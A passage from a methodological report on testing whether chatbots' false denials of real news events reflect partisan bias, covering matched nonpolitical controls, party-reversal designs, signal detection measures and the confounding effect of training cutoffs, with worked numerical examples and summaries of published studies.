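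Celebrity news may be a poor source of matched nonpolitical events because some models wrongly call more of it fake than they do hard news. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, gave four models 1,421 genuine entertainment stories and 379 genuine hard-news stories from the same collection. DeepSeek-V3.2 called 17.5% of the entertainment stories and 7.4% of the hard-news stories fake, and GPT-5.2 called 20.9% and 12.1% fake. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no clear difference. Rewriting entertainment stories in a hard-news style did not reliably reduce the errors. In many of the errors Lai examined, the model had treated claims about private life as impossible to verify, or entertainment reporting as inherently unreliable.

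With DeepSeek or GPT-5.2, a control group of celebrity gossip could raise the nonpolitical denial rate enough to hide a real excess of denials about political events. An officially confirmed death is a better control than a rumoured divorce. A mixture of disasters, sports results, company failures and deaths is better still, because the tester can then check whether the result depends on any one type of event.

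Events also need to be matched on ambiguity, for a similar reason. *ConsistencyAI* (2025), a benchmark of how consistent a model's factual answers are across askers from different demographic groups, found less consistency on politically sensitive and contested topics. Answers about how US housing costs are changing were the least consistent, more so than those on abortion access or the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Housing costs are a political subject, but they also vary by place, period and measure, and *ConsistencyAI* attributes the inconsistency to the number of competing sources as well as the sensitivity of the topics. A disputed election result should therefore be matched with something like an earthquake whose death toll is disputed, not with a football score.

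### Errors outside politics in Full Fact's trial

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has shown that popular chatbots make serious errors about nonpolitical news. In February 2026 it began asking Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models about claims it was checking, shortly before it published its own articles and again afterwards. In the first five months it listed 39 major errors, 33 from before publication and six from after. Most concerned politics, war or immigration. But Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro also accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window as real, and four models accepted an AI-generated image of Earth supposedly from the Artemis II moon mission. ChatGPT and two of the Gemini models accepted a fake picture of a moon crater.

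The list doesn't show that chatbots are worse at politics than at other news. Every item was a claim that Full Fact had already decided to check, and fact-checkers spend much of their time on politics. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked in total, so nobody can calculate error rates for political and nonpolitical news. It also didn't pair the political claims with nonpolitical ones of similar difficulty. Some of the 39 entries cover one model and others cover four.

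Most of the errors are also the opposite of false denials, because the chatbots treated something fake as real. An exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which labelled real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated and repeated the error after Full Fact had published its article. A model that too readily accepts fake pictures can also too readily reject accurate news reports, so the trial can't provide a baseline for denials like the ones about Kirk and Maduro.

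Full Fact tested the models through OpenAI's and Google's developer interfaces, which OpenAI said was not the typical ChatGPT experience. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its consumer website consistently debunked the same claims. These are reasonable objections to using the trial as a guide to what the public sees. They would matter less in a matched comparison, because an old model or an unusual setting would affect both events in each pair, but the result would still apply only to the set-up tested.

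### A worked example with 100 pairs

Suppose a tester assembles 100 well-matched pairs, each with one political and one nonpolitical event, and asks a chatbot about all 200. The chatbot denies 42 of the political events and 38 of the nonpolitical ones, including both events in 30 pairs.

| | Nonpolitical event denied | Nonpolitical event not denied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political event denied | 30 | 12 | 42 |
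| Political event not denied | 8 | 50 | 58 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

The chatbot falsely denied 42 political events and 38 comparable events that had no political content. The best estimate is therefore that about 38 of the 42 political denials would have happened even if the events had not been political. This makes political bias much harder to argue than it would be from the political questions alone.

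The 80 pairs in which both answers went the same way provide no evidence about whether politics made a difference. Of the other 20, 12 went against the political event and 8 against the nonpolitical one. If politics had no effect, each of these 20 pairs would be like the toss of a fair coin, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 8 would occur about half the time (exact two-sided p ≈ 0.50). The split would have to be at least 15 to 5 for that probability to fall below the usual 5% threshold.

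These 100 pairs cannot rule out a moderate effect, because the estimated excess is four percentage points with a 95% confidence interval from about −5 to +13. With 1,000 pairs in the same proportions, the interval would run from about 1 to 7 points. The tester could then say with some confidence that the model did worse on political events, but nearly all the failures would still be generic. Bots and colleagues advise researchers to define a null result before the analysis. A tester who had defined it as an excess of no more than five points would have to call the 100-pair result inconclusive.

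A chatbot can also deny one event in a matched pair and accept the other by chance. Lai re-ran the 249 genuine entertainment stories that DeepSeek had called fake, with the randomness setting at zero, and the verdict changed on 94 of them. A tester should therefore ask about each event several times, in fresh conversations, and compare how often the chatbot denies each one.

### What the comparison cannot show about party

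Suppose the chatbot had denied 60 political events and 38 nonpolitical ones. If the matching was sound, something about politics made it less accurate. But the cause could be training that makes it wary of every sensitive subject. It might then deny 30 events that help one party and 30 that help the other. So a higher count for political events doesn't show whether the errors hurt one party more, or which one.

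A small overall difference can be just as misleading, because errors in opposite directions may cancel out. *Negative controls: Concepts and caveats* (Penning de Vries and Groenwold, 2023) warns epidemiologists that a result close to zero may come from opposing biases. In the worked example, suppose half of the political events were good news for party A and half for party B.

| Political event in the pair | Pairs | Political events denied | Nonpolitical events denied | Only the political event denied | Only the nonpolitical event denied |
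|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good news for party A | 50 | 27 | 19 | 10 | 2 |
| Good news for party B | 50 | 15 | 19 | 2 | 6 |
| All | 100 | 42 | 38 | 12 | 8 |

The totals are the same as before, but the chatbot now denies 54% of the good news for party A and only 30% of the good news for party B. It denied 19 of the nonpolitical events paired with each party's news, so there is no sign that party A's events were older, more obscure or harder to believe. If it had denied 27 of the nonpolitical events paired with party A's news and 15 of those paired with party B's, the same 24-point gap between the parties would have had an ordinary explanation.

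## What can reversing the party show?

Testers can tell whether a chatbot's errors favour one party only by comparing the parties. Party reversal does this by repeating a test with the parties' roles exchanged and everything else kept as close as possible. A tester can use two real events, one involving each party, for which the truth is known, though the events will always differ in more than party. The tester can also swap the names in a single claim or document, which can keep the rest of the wording identical but may turn a true claim into a false one.

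### Trump's shooting and Biden's withdrawal

On 13 July 2024 a gunman shot at Donald Trump during a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. Eight days later President Biden withdrew from the election. Popular chatbots failed on both stories. Those products are now out of date, but the episode illustrates the method of reversing the party well because reporters questioned them about both parties' news within days.

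The Washington Post's *A week of nonstop breaking political news stumps AI chatbots* (2024) reports the chatbots' answers. ChatGPT called reports of an assassination attempt misinformation and still denied the attempt five hours after the shooting, but had the facts right by the next day. Immediately after Biden withdrew, it said he was still running, but it answered correctly an hour later. Hours after the rally, Perplexity said there were no reports of anyone being shot, and it corrected this later in the day. It still listed Biden as a candidate on the day he withdrew. Microsoft's Copilot confirmed Biden's withdrawal almost immediately but refused to say who was running for president. The chatbots also struggled that week with Trump's choice of J. D. Vance as his running mate and with Biden's positive covid test.

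Hostility to Republicans can't explain why the same chatbots missed two big stories about a Democrat. Slow updating can explain all four failures, so it is much more likely to be the main cause, though there could still be a smaller political bias as well. ChatGPT took longer to get the shooting right than the withdrawal. This could be because Biden announced his own decision, while early reports from the rally were confused and some people claimed that nobody had tried to kill Trump, but a critic could also read the delay as reluctance to report an attack on him. It is also unclear which party a denial of Biden's withdrawal would help, since it hid both a crisis in the Democratic campaign and the chance of a stronger candidate.

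At the time, many people saw only the Republican half of the pair. Širovnik (2024), writing for the fact-checking site Logically Facts, quotes X users who accused Google and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, of trying to erase the shooting from history. Širovnik also quotes a ChatGPT answer that there was "no evidence or credible reports" of an attempt on Trump's life. Fox News later reported a similar ChatGPT answer about Charlie Kirk.

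Meta's chatbot is a harder case, because Meta had deliberately programmed it not to answer questions about the shooting. Kaplan (2024), then Meta's vice president for global policy, explained in *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses* that the company wanted to avoid spreading errors while reports were still confused. In a small number of cases the chatbot answered anyway, and sometimes said that the shooting hadn't happened. Kaplan denied that bias was to blame. In the Post's tests, Meta AI also gave a correct answer about Vance and then deleted it, which partly supports Kaplan's denial because it shows that the restrictions went beyond the shooting. But Vance is a Republican too, and the Post quotes no answer from Meta AI about Biden. To test for bias, we would also need to know whether Meta would have blocked questions about an attack on a Democrat.

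### Charlie Kirk and Melissa Hortman

The closest real counterpart to Kirk's killing is the killing of Melissa Hortman, a former Democratic speaker of the Minnesota House. On 14 June 2025 a gunman killed Hortman and her husband at their home. He also shot a state senator and the senator's wife, who both survived. Officials called Hortman's killing a politically motivated assassination, according to Axios' *Trump amplifies false claims about Melissa Hortman's murder* (2026).

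Grok made a similar mistake after each killing. KNSI's *Grok falsely links CentraCare physician to Minnesota lawmaker shooting suspect* (2025) reports that in June Grok linked the suspect, Vance Boelter, to a doctor who shared his surname but had no connection to him. In September, CBS News found ten posts in which Grok named the wrong suspect in Kirk's killing before the authorities released the real one's name. The error counts aren't comparable, because CBS went looking for errors, while the Minnesota error made the news after the doctor's employer issued a correction. Still, Grok accused innocent people after attacks on both parties, so it probably has a general problem with breaking news.

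Those errors concern who committed the killings. No published test appears to have asked one version of a chatbot, with the same settings, whether each killing happened. Even that test would be hard to interpret, because its results would depend on the model's training cutoff. The table shows what to expect from a model with no political slant and no search.

| Training cutoff | Killing of Hortman, June 2025 | Killing of Kirk, September 2025 | Likely pattern of denials |
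|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Absent from the training data | Absent from the training data | Both deaths |
| August 2025 | Present | Absent | Only the conservative's death |
| Mid-2026 | Present, with less coverage | Present, with more coverage | Neither, or only the Democrat's death |

The same unbiased design could therefore look hostile to conservatives in one version and to Democrats in the next. The pattern in the last row arises because Kirk was more famous and received more coverage, so a model is more likely to miss Hortman's death than his.

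Search would reduce the effect of the cutoff, but it would bring in different false stories. *How conservative X accounts promoted wild theory implicating Gov. Tim Walz* (Czopek, 2025) describes posts that tied Minnesota's Democratic governor to Hortman's killing, and Axios reports that in January 2026 President Trump shared a video promoting such claims. PolitiFact reports that after Kirk's death, the podcaster Candace Owens claimed that people inside his organisation had betrayed him. In both theories the victim is dead, so they are more likely to corrupt a model's answers about motive and blame than to make it deny the death.

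A tester can also reverse a question about motive. The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative outlet, reports that when asked for a recent assassination motivated by right-wing ideology, ChatGPT named Kirk's but added that investigators had not confirmed such a motive. Perplexity named both Kirk's and Hortman's, and dated hers to June 2024, a year too early. The outlet treats naming Kirk's as an error that shifts blame to the right. But the question assumes that a recent example exists, and a chatbot may respond with the most famous recent assassination whatever its motive. If ChatGPT were asked for one motivated by left-wing ideology and named Hortman's, with a similar caveat, the leading question would be the likely cause. If it made this kind of error only when the error blamed the right, the case for bias would be much stronger.

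Older events are easier to match closely. Gunmen shot the Democratic congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords in 2011 and the Republican congressman Steve Scalise in 2017, and both survived. But any current model has been trained on extensive coverage of both attacks, so it is unlikely to deny either one. A tester studying false denials needs recent events, which are harder to match. The practical solution is to use many imperfect pairs, chosen so that the Republican's event is the earlier one in half of them and the Democrat's event is the more famous one in half. Differences in date and fame then cancel out on average, though they remain within each pair.

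### Swapping names in a claim

A tester who can't find a matching event can invent one. For example, the tester could take "A gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah" and replace Kirk with a well-known liberal activist. The date, place and other wording stay the same, but the new sentence is false. A well-informed chatbot will accept the first sentence and reject the second, and a careless tester could conclude that it plays down violence against liberals.

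The swap can also change how likely the claim sounds. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, a 2025 study of false assumptions about German politics, found that a GPT model rejected 94% of those describing an unlikely scenario but only 74% of those describing a likely one. The difference between parties was smaller, with the model rejecting 91% of false assumptions about the Left party and the far-right AfD and 83% of those about the centre-left SPD and the centre-right CDU. Some of that gap may also come from plausibility, because the SPD and CDU have often governed together and the Left and the AfD have not. A swap that makes a claim less believable could therefore affect the rejection rate more than the change of party does.

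Fictional scenarios avoid the problem of known facts. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) uses future scenarios about war crimes and other violations of international law, and swaps the aggressor and the victim. For example, Russia attacks Ukraine in one version and Ukraine attacks Russia in the other. Seven models each analysed 800 such pairs, and an AI judge scored the differences between the two answers, mainly in framing, severity, argument, legal standards and blame. All seven treated countries in conflict or political tension less evenly than fictional countries or real ones with no recent conflict.

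Much of this concerns tone and argument, but one result comes close to false denial. In 22.3% of the pairs involving conflict or tension, the Chinese model Qwen3.5-122B rejected the scenario as untrue or impossible for one country but not the other. The larger Qwen3.5-397B did so in 14.2%, and no other model exceeded 2.8%. Telling the Qwen models to accept the hypothetical premise made their answers more even, which suggests that plausibility was part of the cause, though perhaps not all of it. Both Qwen models were also unusually uneven in scenarios involving China, and if those scenarios were simply less plausible, the other models should have shown a similar pattern. Something in Qwen's training, such as a safety rule or a political slant, probably contributed.

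The study also measured how much answers vary for no political reason. Answers differed considerably even when only the wording of the prompt's opening sentence changed. Swapping countries in conflict or tension added 1.24 points to that difference on a 15-point scale, while swapping control countries added 0.57. Without a baseline for rewording, a tester could mistake ordinary variation between long answers for bias.

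### Swapping the speaker, the document or the wording

Swapping the people in an event changes the claim, but a tester can keep the claim the same and change who makes it. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) gave models claims that PolitiFact had rated and varied the profile of the person posting them. They mainly studied occupation, not party, but their method would suit either. They measured how well each model separated true claims from false ones and, separately, whether a poster's job made it more likely to answer "false". They also varied irrelevant details, such as the poster's star sign and favourite colour, to see how much the answers changed by chance.

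One open training recipe made models more likely to doubt posters with lower-status jobs, by less than one percentage point. The same models got better at separating true from false, so an audit of accuracy alone would have shown an improvement and missed this change. None of seven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google doubted lower-status posters more. Detecting effects this small took tens of thousands of prompts per model.

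Reversing a poster's party is easy, but interpreting a difference between the answers takes care, because party can be weak evidence about whether a claim is true. AlDahoul and Zaki varied party only on politically neutral claims, where it should matter least. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) added the speaker's real party to fact-checked statements and found little sign that this improved the models' judgement. This test is less informative because the label was always correct, so it can't show how a model would judge a Republican's statement if it were attributed to a Democrat.

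Researchers can also swap the document a model is given. In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash short passages about parties' positions in the 2025 German and Dutch elections. In one version, each passage credited a party with its most distant opponent's position. In the German test, the models' average scores for faithfulness, impartiality and appropriate confidence stayed within one percentage point of the 97% they achieved with correct passages. The models mostly reported the position in the passage, even when it contradicted what they had probably learned about the party.

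That is reassuring about how a chatbot uses clear documents, but it tests reading rather than knowledge. A model that faithfully reports a false passage still misinforms the user. Scores also differed more between parties when the evidence was poor. With no relevant passage, Qwen and Claude often answered from memory. Qwen scored 28 points lower on the German Left party than on the others, largely because it relied on memory more often for that party. The party label may have the most influence when a search finds nothing useful, so testers should reverse the parties in that condition too.

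*PolBiX* (Jakob, 2025) rewrote German claims with friendlier or harsher terms that suggested different political views without changing the facts. Judgemental words affected six models' true-or-false verdicts more than the claim's political leaning did, although a few models showed signs of political bias. A tester who writes "regime" in one version and "government" in the other may therefore be measuring a reaction to harsh language rather than political bias.

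Some other recent work uses carefully matched prompts but doesn't test facts. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked models to praise and criticise paired subjects such as Obama and Reagan. AI judges scored how even the tone was across each pair and how helpful the answers were. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% for evenness of tone and 76.3% for helpfulness. A model could score perfectly on both and still misstate when Reagan took office. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) had models play Spanish voters and rate the same posts with no author named and under the names of three party leaders. Any consistent difference must come from the name, but the ratings don't measure whether the model gets facts right.

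The closest design is in a 2026 repository by Lamasheva, which swaps party labels on fact-checked claims. AlDahoul and Zaki mention it but don't give its results. The other newer studies either test political even-handedness but not facts about events, or test true-or-false verdicts without reversing the party.

### Why a test needs both true and false claims

A model can be wrong by rejecting a true claim or accepting a false one. Tests of false denials use only true events, so they detect only the first kind of error. Suppose a model rejects 40% of true claims that help Republicans and 20% of true claims that help Democrats. It may apply a stricter standard to claims that help Republicans, or it may have learned more about Democrats. Testing the model on false claims as well can distinguish between these explanations.

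Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates the two explanations mathematically. It treats every claim as having a credibility score, which tends to be higher for true claims. The model accepts claims whose scores exceed a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how far apart the scores of true and false claims are. The response threshold, written c, measures how much credibility the model requires:

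d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of true claims the model accepts, and F is the share of false claims it accepts. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes zero and higher shares become positive. A higher c means the model accepts claims less readily. These formulas assume that the scores of true and false claims form bell curves of equal width.

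The table applies them to three invented models.

| Model and claims | True claims rejected | False claims accepted | Sensitivity d′ | Threshold c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful model, claims helping either party | 40% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Slanted model, pro-Republican claims | 40% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Slanted model, pro-Democratic claims | 20% | 25% | 1.52 | −0.08 |
| Unevenly informed model, pro-Republican claims | 40% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
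| Unevenly informed model, pro-Democratic claims | 20% | 3% | 2.72 | 0.52 |

The doubtful model makes many mistakes, but equally often for both parties. The slanted model separates true from false almost equally well for both parties, yet it accepts pro-Democratic claims much more readily, whether they are true or false. The unevenly informed model rejects the same shares of true claims as the slanted one, but it accepts fewer false pro-Democratic claims than false pro-Republican ones because it has more information about Democrats.

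Overall accuracy would barely show the slant. With equal numbers of true and false claims, the slanted model is right about 75% of pro-Republican claims and 77.5% of pro-Democratic ones. Accepting more true pro-Democratic claims raises its accuracy, and accepting more false ones lowers it by nearly as much, although both favour Democrats.

For denials like those about Kirk, suitable false claims would be hoaxes about the deaths of living politicians and activists, equally believable and split evenly between the parties. A chatbot that denied real attacks on conservatives but accepted hoaxes about attacks on liberals would fit the slanted pattern. One that dismissed every report, true or false, about either side would be too sceptical about violent news in general.

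A tester shouldn't simply take claims from a fact-checker's archive. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023) found that false statements in US archives mentioned Democrats more often than true ones did, but found no significant difference for Republicans. A model could therefore do slightly better than chance by rejecting every claim that mentioned a Democrat. Using as many true claims as false ones for each party would remove that advantage.

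### A balanced set of headlines from 2023

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) used 40 political headlines, half true and half false, with half favouring Democrats and half favouring Republicans. They asked the early-2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, whether each was likely to be true. It called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it called three true and four false, and was unsure about 13.

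These results are out of date as a measure of ability, but they show a very cautious model whose scores depend heavily on how "unsure" answers are counted. If they count as rejections, ChatGPT accepted 15% of the true headlines and none of the false ones. If they count as acceptances, it accepted 80% and 10%. A tester should report unsure answers separately, because admitting ignorance is much less harmful than denying something true.

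The article's main results don't divide ChatGPT's verdicts by party, and the set is too small for a convincing comparison. There were ten true headlines for each party, and even if all four wrongful rejections had been of one party's headlines, a split that extreme would occur by chance about 9% of the time. Balancing headlines by truth and party also doesn't automatically balance them by other features, such as date. The false headlines were older, so the model was more likely to have encountered them in training.

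When ChatGPT wrongly rejected true headlines in the experiment, participants who saw its verdicts were 12.75 percentage points less likely to believe those headlines than participants who saw no fact-checks. If a model made this error mainly on one party's news, readers' beliefs could shift in the same direction.

Newer models still need help fact-checking political claims, but *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) found that they performed well when given a curated database of fact-checks. Anyone reporting a party-reversal test should therefore state what evidence the model had.

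### Favourable and unfavourable falsehoods

A model may treat false claims that flatter a politician differently from those that attack one, whatever the politician's party. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) tested this with one flattering and one damaging falsehood about each of six national leaders, including Trump and Biden. They instructed GPT-4o and DeepSeek to hold a particular opinion of a leader, from very unfavourable to very favourable, and then asked how much the models agreed with the claims.

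Both models agreed more with flattering falsehoods as the assigned opinion became more favourable. GPT-4o's agreement with damaging falsehoods changed much less, and DeepSeek's hardly changed for claims about Emmanuel Macron and Xi Jinping. The researchers suggest that safeguards against abusive content suppress attacks more than praise. A test therefore needs both kinds of claim about each party, because pairing flattering claims about one with damaging claims about the other could make a general safeguard look like partisan bias.

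Because the researchers assigned the opinions, the experiment shows that an instructed attitude can change factual answers, but not that a model's ordinary attitudes do. The experiment also included no true claims, so the results can't separate a change in threshold from a change in sensitivity.

The claims about Trump and Biden are also poorly matched. The flattering claim about Trump was that he had not lost the 2020 election, and the damaging claim about Biden was that he had stolen it through voter fraud. These are almost the same claim, and both help Trump. The flattering claim about Biden praised his skill in international relations. Rejecting a much-debunked story about an election is a different task from judging praise for someone's competence, so a difference in results between the two leaders could come from the claims themselves.

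### The same dispute about people

Psychologists have used party reversal on human partisans for decades but still disagree about what it measures. In a typical experiment, researchers give participants the same study or policy but change whether it supports the participants' side. In *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (2019), Peter Ditto and colleagues combined 51 such experiments. Liberals and conservatives both judged information more favourably when it suited their politics, and to nearly the same degree.

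Jonathan Baron and John Jost replied in *False Equivalence* (2019) that this didn't show equal bias. The original researchers had not chosen their materials to compare the two sides, so the selection could have hidden a difference. More fundamentally, Baron and Jost argued that a judgement can't be called biased without a standard of accuracy or consistency. Someone who rates a surprising study as weaker than an expected one may be reasoning well. This argument is a strong reason to use claims whose truth is known, though the experiments still have some value because a consistent double standard needs explaining.

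Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand made a related objection in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020). Changing the party that a piece of information helps also changes how well the information fits what people already believe. So two people who weigh evidence the same way can reach different conclusions without wanting either side to win.

Suppose a news report is four times as likely to appear if an event happened as if it didn't. Anyone who reads it should multiply their odds that the event happened by four. Someone who started with a 50% chance that the event happened should rise to 80%, while someone who started at 10% should rise only to about 31%. The first reader now believes the report and the second doesn't, even though both updated by the same factor.

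Chatbots make this problem easier to study because a tester can ask for a probability in one fresh conversation, then supply the report in another and ask again. A person would remember the first question. If the model goes from 50% to 80% for one party's event and from 10% to 31% for the other's, it has given the report the same weight in both cases, because the odds have risen about fourfold each time. If the second probability rises only to 18%, the odds have roughly doubled, and the model has given the report less weight.

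Even if a model gives the evidence equal weight for both parties, its starting probability may be biased. If it started at 10% because the particular event was unusual, the difference is due to the difficulty of the question. If it started there because it treats good news about one party as less credible, that is bias under the definition of B, even if the model then handles the evidence impartially. To separate these causes, the tester can describe an invented event involving an unnamed politician, change only the party, and ask for the starting probability again.

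## How can outdated knowledge be separated from party?

News that breaks after a model's training cutoff mostly concerns whoever is in government. A model that simply lacks recent information will therefore make more mistakes about the governing party than about the opposition. In the definition of B, the model's knowledge (k) changes along with the partisan valence (v), so comparing the two parties' error rates can't show whether k or v caused the errors.

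Political scientists call the extra coverage of those in power the "incumbency bonus", and *The Incumbency Bonus Revisited* (2015) notes that studies have documented it repeatedly. In May and June 2018, mainstream American newspapers cited 2.5 times as many Republicans as Democrats. An article in The Conversation explained that this need not be bias, because Republicans then held the White House, both houses of Congress and 33 governorships. Good Authority's *Incumbents dominate the news. But does it help or hurt them?* describes President Trump's visibility as an extreme case of the same pattern. According to the GDELT Project, which tracks news coverage, cable-news airtime mentioning Trump settled at 15,000 to 25,000 seconds (about four to seven hours) a day after the 2024 election.

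For many models released in 2025, the events too recent to appear in their training data happened almost entirely under one party's administration. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) lists the training cutoffs that developers declared, including November 2024 for Grok 4 and January 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4. Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025, so the training data for those models covered nearly all of the Biden administration and almost nothing of Trump's second administration.

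### An 18-point gap with no party effect

A hypothetical model is wrong about 40% of events after its cutoff and 5% of earlier ones, regardless of party. A tester asks it about 400 events.

| | Republican events | Wrong answers | Democratic events | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | 160 | 64 | 40 | 16 |
| Before the cutoff | 60 | 3 | 140 | 7 |
| All | 220 | 67 (30.5%) | 180 | 23 (12.8%) |

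The dates produce a gap of almost 18 percentage points, although the model treats the parties identically. A standard significance test can't identify this cause. It only shows that a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 tests.

The gap is the product of two differences. The share of events that came after the cutoff is 72.7% for Republicans and 22.2% for Democrats, and the model's error rate is 35 points higher after the cutoff than before it:

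(0.727 − 0.222) × (0.40 − 0.05) = 0.177

If Democrats had been in power after the cutoff, the same model would have produced the same gap against them. The gap therefore shouldn't be counted in B or in the total effect T. It also doesn't show the direction of the error.

### Finding where a model's knowledge ends

To separate the effect of outdated knowledge from the effect of party, a tester has to know which events happened after the model's training cutoff. The tester can use the cutoff date the developer publishes or the one the model gives when asked, but both can be misleading.

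Developers publish training cutoffs to warn users when answers may become unreliable. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model may still know about later events, because the date may cover only the main body of training text and leave out user feedback collected later. GPT-4o, for example, had a declared cutoff of October 2023. When the researchers asked it when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, it said there was no public record of a meeting. When they added an instruction giving its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly answered 15 November. They caution that it may have guessed, because the press was already discussing a visit in October.

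A company can also add later facts to a chatbot's standing instructions. Paleka and colleagues cite a report that the Claude app's instructions included Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. Such an addition would distort a comparison between parties, because it corrects one prominent fact about one party and leaves the rest of the model's knowledge out of date. Paleka and colleagues suggest allowing a buffer of a few months after the declared cutoff. A model's release date is a safer limit, provided nobody updates the instructions afterwards.

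Pęzik and colleagues instead measured cutoffs from models' answers. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, grouped them into stories and had a language model draft about 8,400 questions. They hand-picked 1,713 of these, about seven for each week, keeping only questions whose answers would have been hard to predict. They asked every model every question and allowed it to answer "I don't know". Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct answer, and its scores closely matched those of two human raters on a sample of 500 questions.

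The researchers then used an algorithm called PELT to find changepoints, the dates at which a model's average score shifts. PELT divides the scores into consecutive periods, each with its own average, and chooses the division that minimises this sum:

(variation of scores within periods) + β × (number of changepoints)

The penalty β makes the algorithm less likely to treat a random dip as a changepoint. PELT can find several changepoints, so it doesn't require a model's knowledge to end all at once.

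Grok 4's average score stayed near 1.7 from 2021 until late 2024. PELT placed changepoints at 18 November 2024 and 1 January 2025, and the share of questions that Grok declined to answer rose from 6.5% to 77.0%. This fits the declared cutoff of November 2024. But when the researchers asked Grok 4 for its cutoff, it gave a date about a year earlier. A tester who relied on that date would have classed most of the 2024 election campaign as falling after the model's cutoff.

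| Model | Declared cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured changepoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |

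A falling score can mean that a model lacks information or that its developer trained it to decline questions about recent events. After their last changepoints, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of questions, while the small model Gemma 3 4B declined only 13%. A model that declines nearly everything after its cutoff will make few false denials about either party, so the confound in the worked example is largest for models that keep answering.

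Automatic scoring can also miss errors caused by outdated knowledge. Pęzik and colleagues warn that if a model said the boxer George Foreman was still alive in 2025, the scoring model might accept the answer, although Foreman died in March of that year. A study of false denials should therefore have people check such answers.

*TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) used more than 23,000 questions about events from 2015 to April 2025, taken from Wikipedia's year-by-year pages and the news reports they cite. Across nine models, accuracy was fairly stable for events up to 2022 and dropped for events from 2023 to 2025, and most models declined to answer questions about the later events much more often. Both changes match the models' declared cutoffs, which all fell in 2023 or 2024. But the Brazilian model Sabiá-3 often declined questions about events well before its cutoff, so a refusal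 doesn't prove that an event is too recent for the model to know about.

### Cutoffs that depend on the questions

A measured cutoff also depends on the kind of fact tested. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on US financial facts tied to specific dates, including monthly exchange rates, share prices and interest-rate decisions. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, two years before its last changepoint in *LLMLagBench*, probably because far fewer texts mention a monthly exchange rate than a front-page story. A tester studying political denials should measure the cutoff with news events as prominent as those in the main test.

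Qian and colleagues also compared models' accuracy with their self-reported knowledge. GPT-5 chose the right answer for 76% of the facts in the main accuracy measure but claimed to know only 38% of the full set. On facts it claimed not to know, it was still right 61% of the time, against about 27% for random guessing. GPT-4o's disclaimers were more reliable, since it was right on only 34% of the facts it claimed not to know.

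This weakens a method that Guo and colleagues used in their misinformation study. They needed events that GPT-4o-mini had no information about, so they questioned it in two stages. For each of 20 news topics, they first asked when the event happened, whether the model had reliable knowledge of it, which specific facts it could recall and how confident it was. They kept the eight topics that it dated after its cutoff and reported knowing nothing about. They then showed it 800 false claims about those topics and asked for the basis of each verdict. It reported having no reliable basis for 398 verdicts and relying on general knowledge of the subject for 370.

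The second stage is useful because a model can often judge a new claim from old knowledge. For example, it can reject a claim about microchips at the World Economic Forum without any information about that year's meeting. But both stages rely on the model's own reports. One of the eight topics was Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's plan for a conservative administration. Heritage set it up in 2022, well before the model's October 2023 cutoff. GPT-4o-mini may have had little information about it, or more than it reported. Scored questions about specific facts, including a forced guess after each "I don't know", would help distinguish these possibilities.

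Zhang and Stadie used a simpler check in their study of fabricated news. They asked five models about roughly 20 dated events from 2026, and every model answered "unknown" to all of them. This is reassuring, but requiring the models to guess would have made the check stronger.

### Why knowledge thins out before the cutoff

Events in the last months before a model's training cutoff have had little time to gather coverage. After a political killing, for example, the trial, books and anniversary articles may all come too late for the training data. Pęzik and colleagues also cite research that found many outdated pages in newer collections of web text, so a collection can contain much less recent text than its closing date suggests.

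Training in several phases can have a similar effect. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 out of 2 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on those from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later ones. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the main training data may have ended in early 2023 and that Anthropic later added a more limited selection of newer text. Anthropic's declared cutoff of January 2025 is close to the end of the model's knowledge, but it does not show that the model knows less about the preceding 22 months than about earlier events.

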